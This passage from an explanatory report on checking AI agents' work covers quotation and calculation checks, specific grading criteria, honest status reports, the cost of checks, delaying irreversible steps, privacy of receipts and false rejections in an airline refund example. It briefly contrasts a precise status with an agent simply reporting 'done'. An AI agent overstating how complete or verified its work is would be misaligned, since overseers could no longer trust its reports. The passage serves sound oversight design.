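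For a brief on a drug's side effects, software can confirm that the agent opened each cited paper, that every quotation appears in its source and that the calculations give the same answer when repeated. A grader can assess more of the work than these checks do if its criteria are specific. Anthropic's documentation recommends "The CSV contains a price column with numeric values" over "The data looks good". But a brief can meet every criterion and still reach the wrong conclusion, so an expert should read it if an important decision depends on it.

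The final status should reflect these limits. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* recommends stating what someone checked and where, separately from how confident they are and whether the work is correct. A useful status might be "14 of 20 papers opened, all quotations checked, conclusions not reviewed" rather than "done".

Some advice can be tested later, such as a sales forecast or a tax return that the authorities accept or reject. The principal can set a date for that check when assigning the task. Good advice can turn out badly, so one bad outcome is weak evidence, and it makes more sense to judge many similar cases together.

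### Delay, privacy and false rejection

Checks slow the work down and can make it more expensive. In one of Anthropic's comparisons, a system that included a planning agent and a testing agent cost over 20 times as much as a single agent, although it also attempted a much more ambitious program. With a newer model, the testing agent became unnecessary for tasks the model could do reliably. A firm should measure what each check catches after every major update and remove those that no longer justify their cost.

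A task can also move forward before every check is complete. The airline could email the passenger a receipt as soon as the ledger check passes, but wait for the final status before paying the agent's supplier. Steps that are hard to undo, such as deleting records, should wait for stronger evidence.

Receipts and logs create a privacy risk. *Actions with Receipts* (2026) warns that they can retain sensitive content or identifiers that someone could link to a person, and recommends restricting access, collecting less data and limiting how long it is kept. Storing hashes instead of the original text helps, but it doesn't hide predictable information. Anyone with the hash of a refund amount could hash every likely amount until one matches, so the software should add a secret random value before hashing. Figuera's receipts are encrypted, but their public part reveals which service signed each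 one.

False rejections affect honest agents' work and, more importantly, the people waiting for it. In the refund example, the ledger check and the customers' replies together flag 18 of the 900 correct refunds. The customers owed those refunds lose nothing if the airline delays only the task's final status, but they could wait days for their money if it also freezes the payments. The airline should also count how many flagged refunds its staff later approve, because the check needs repair if nearly all of them are correct.
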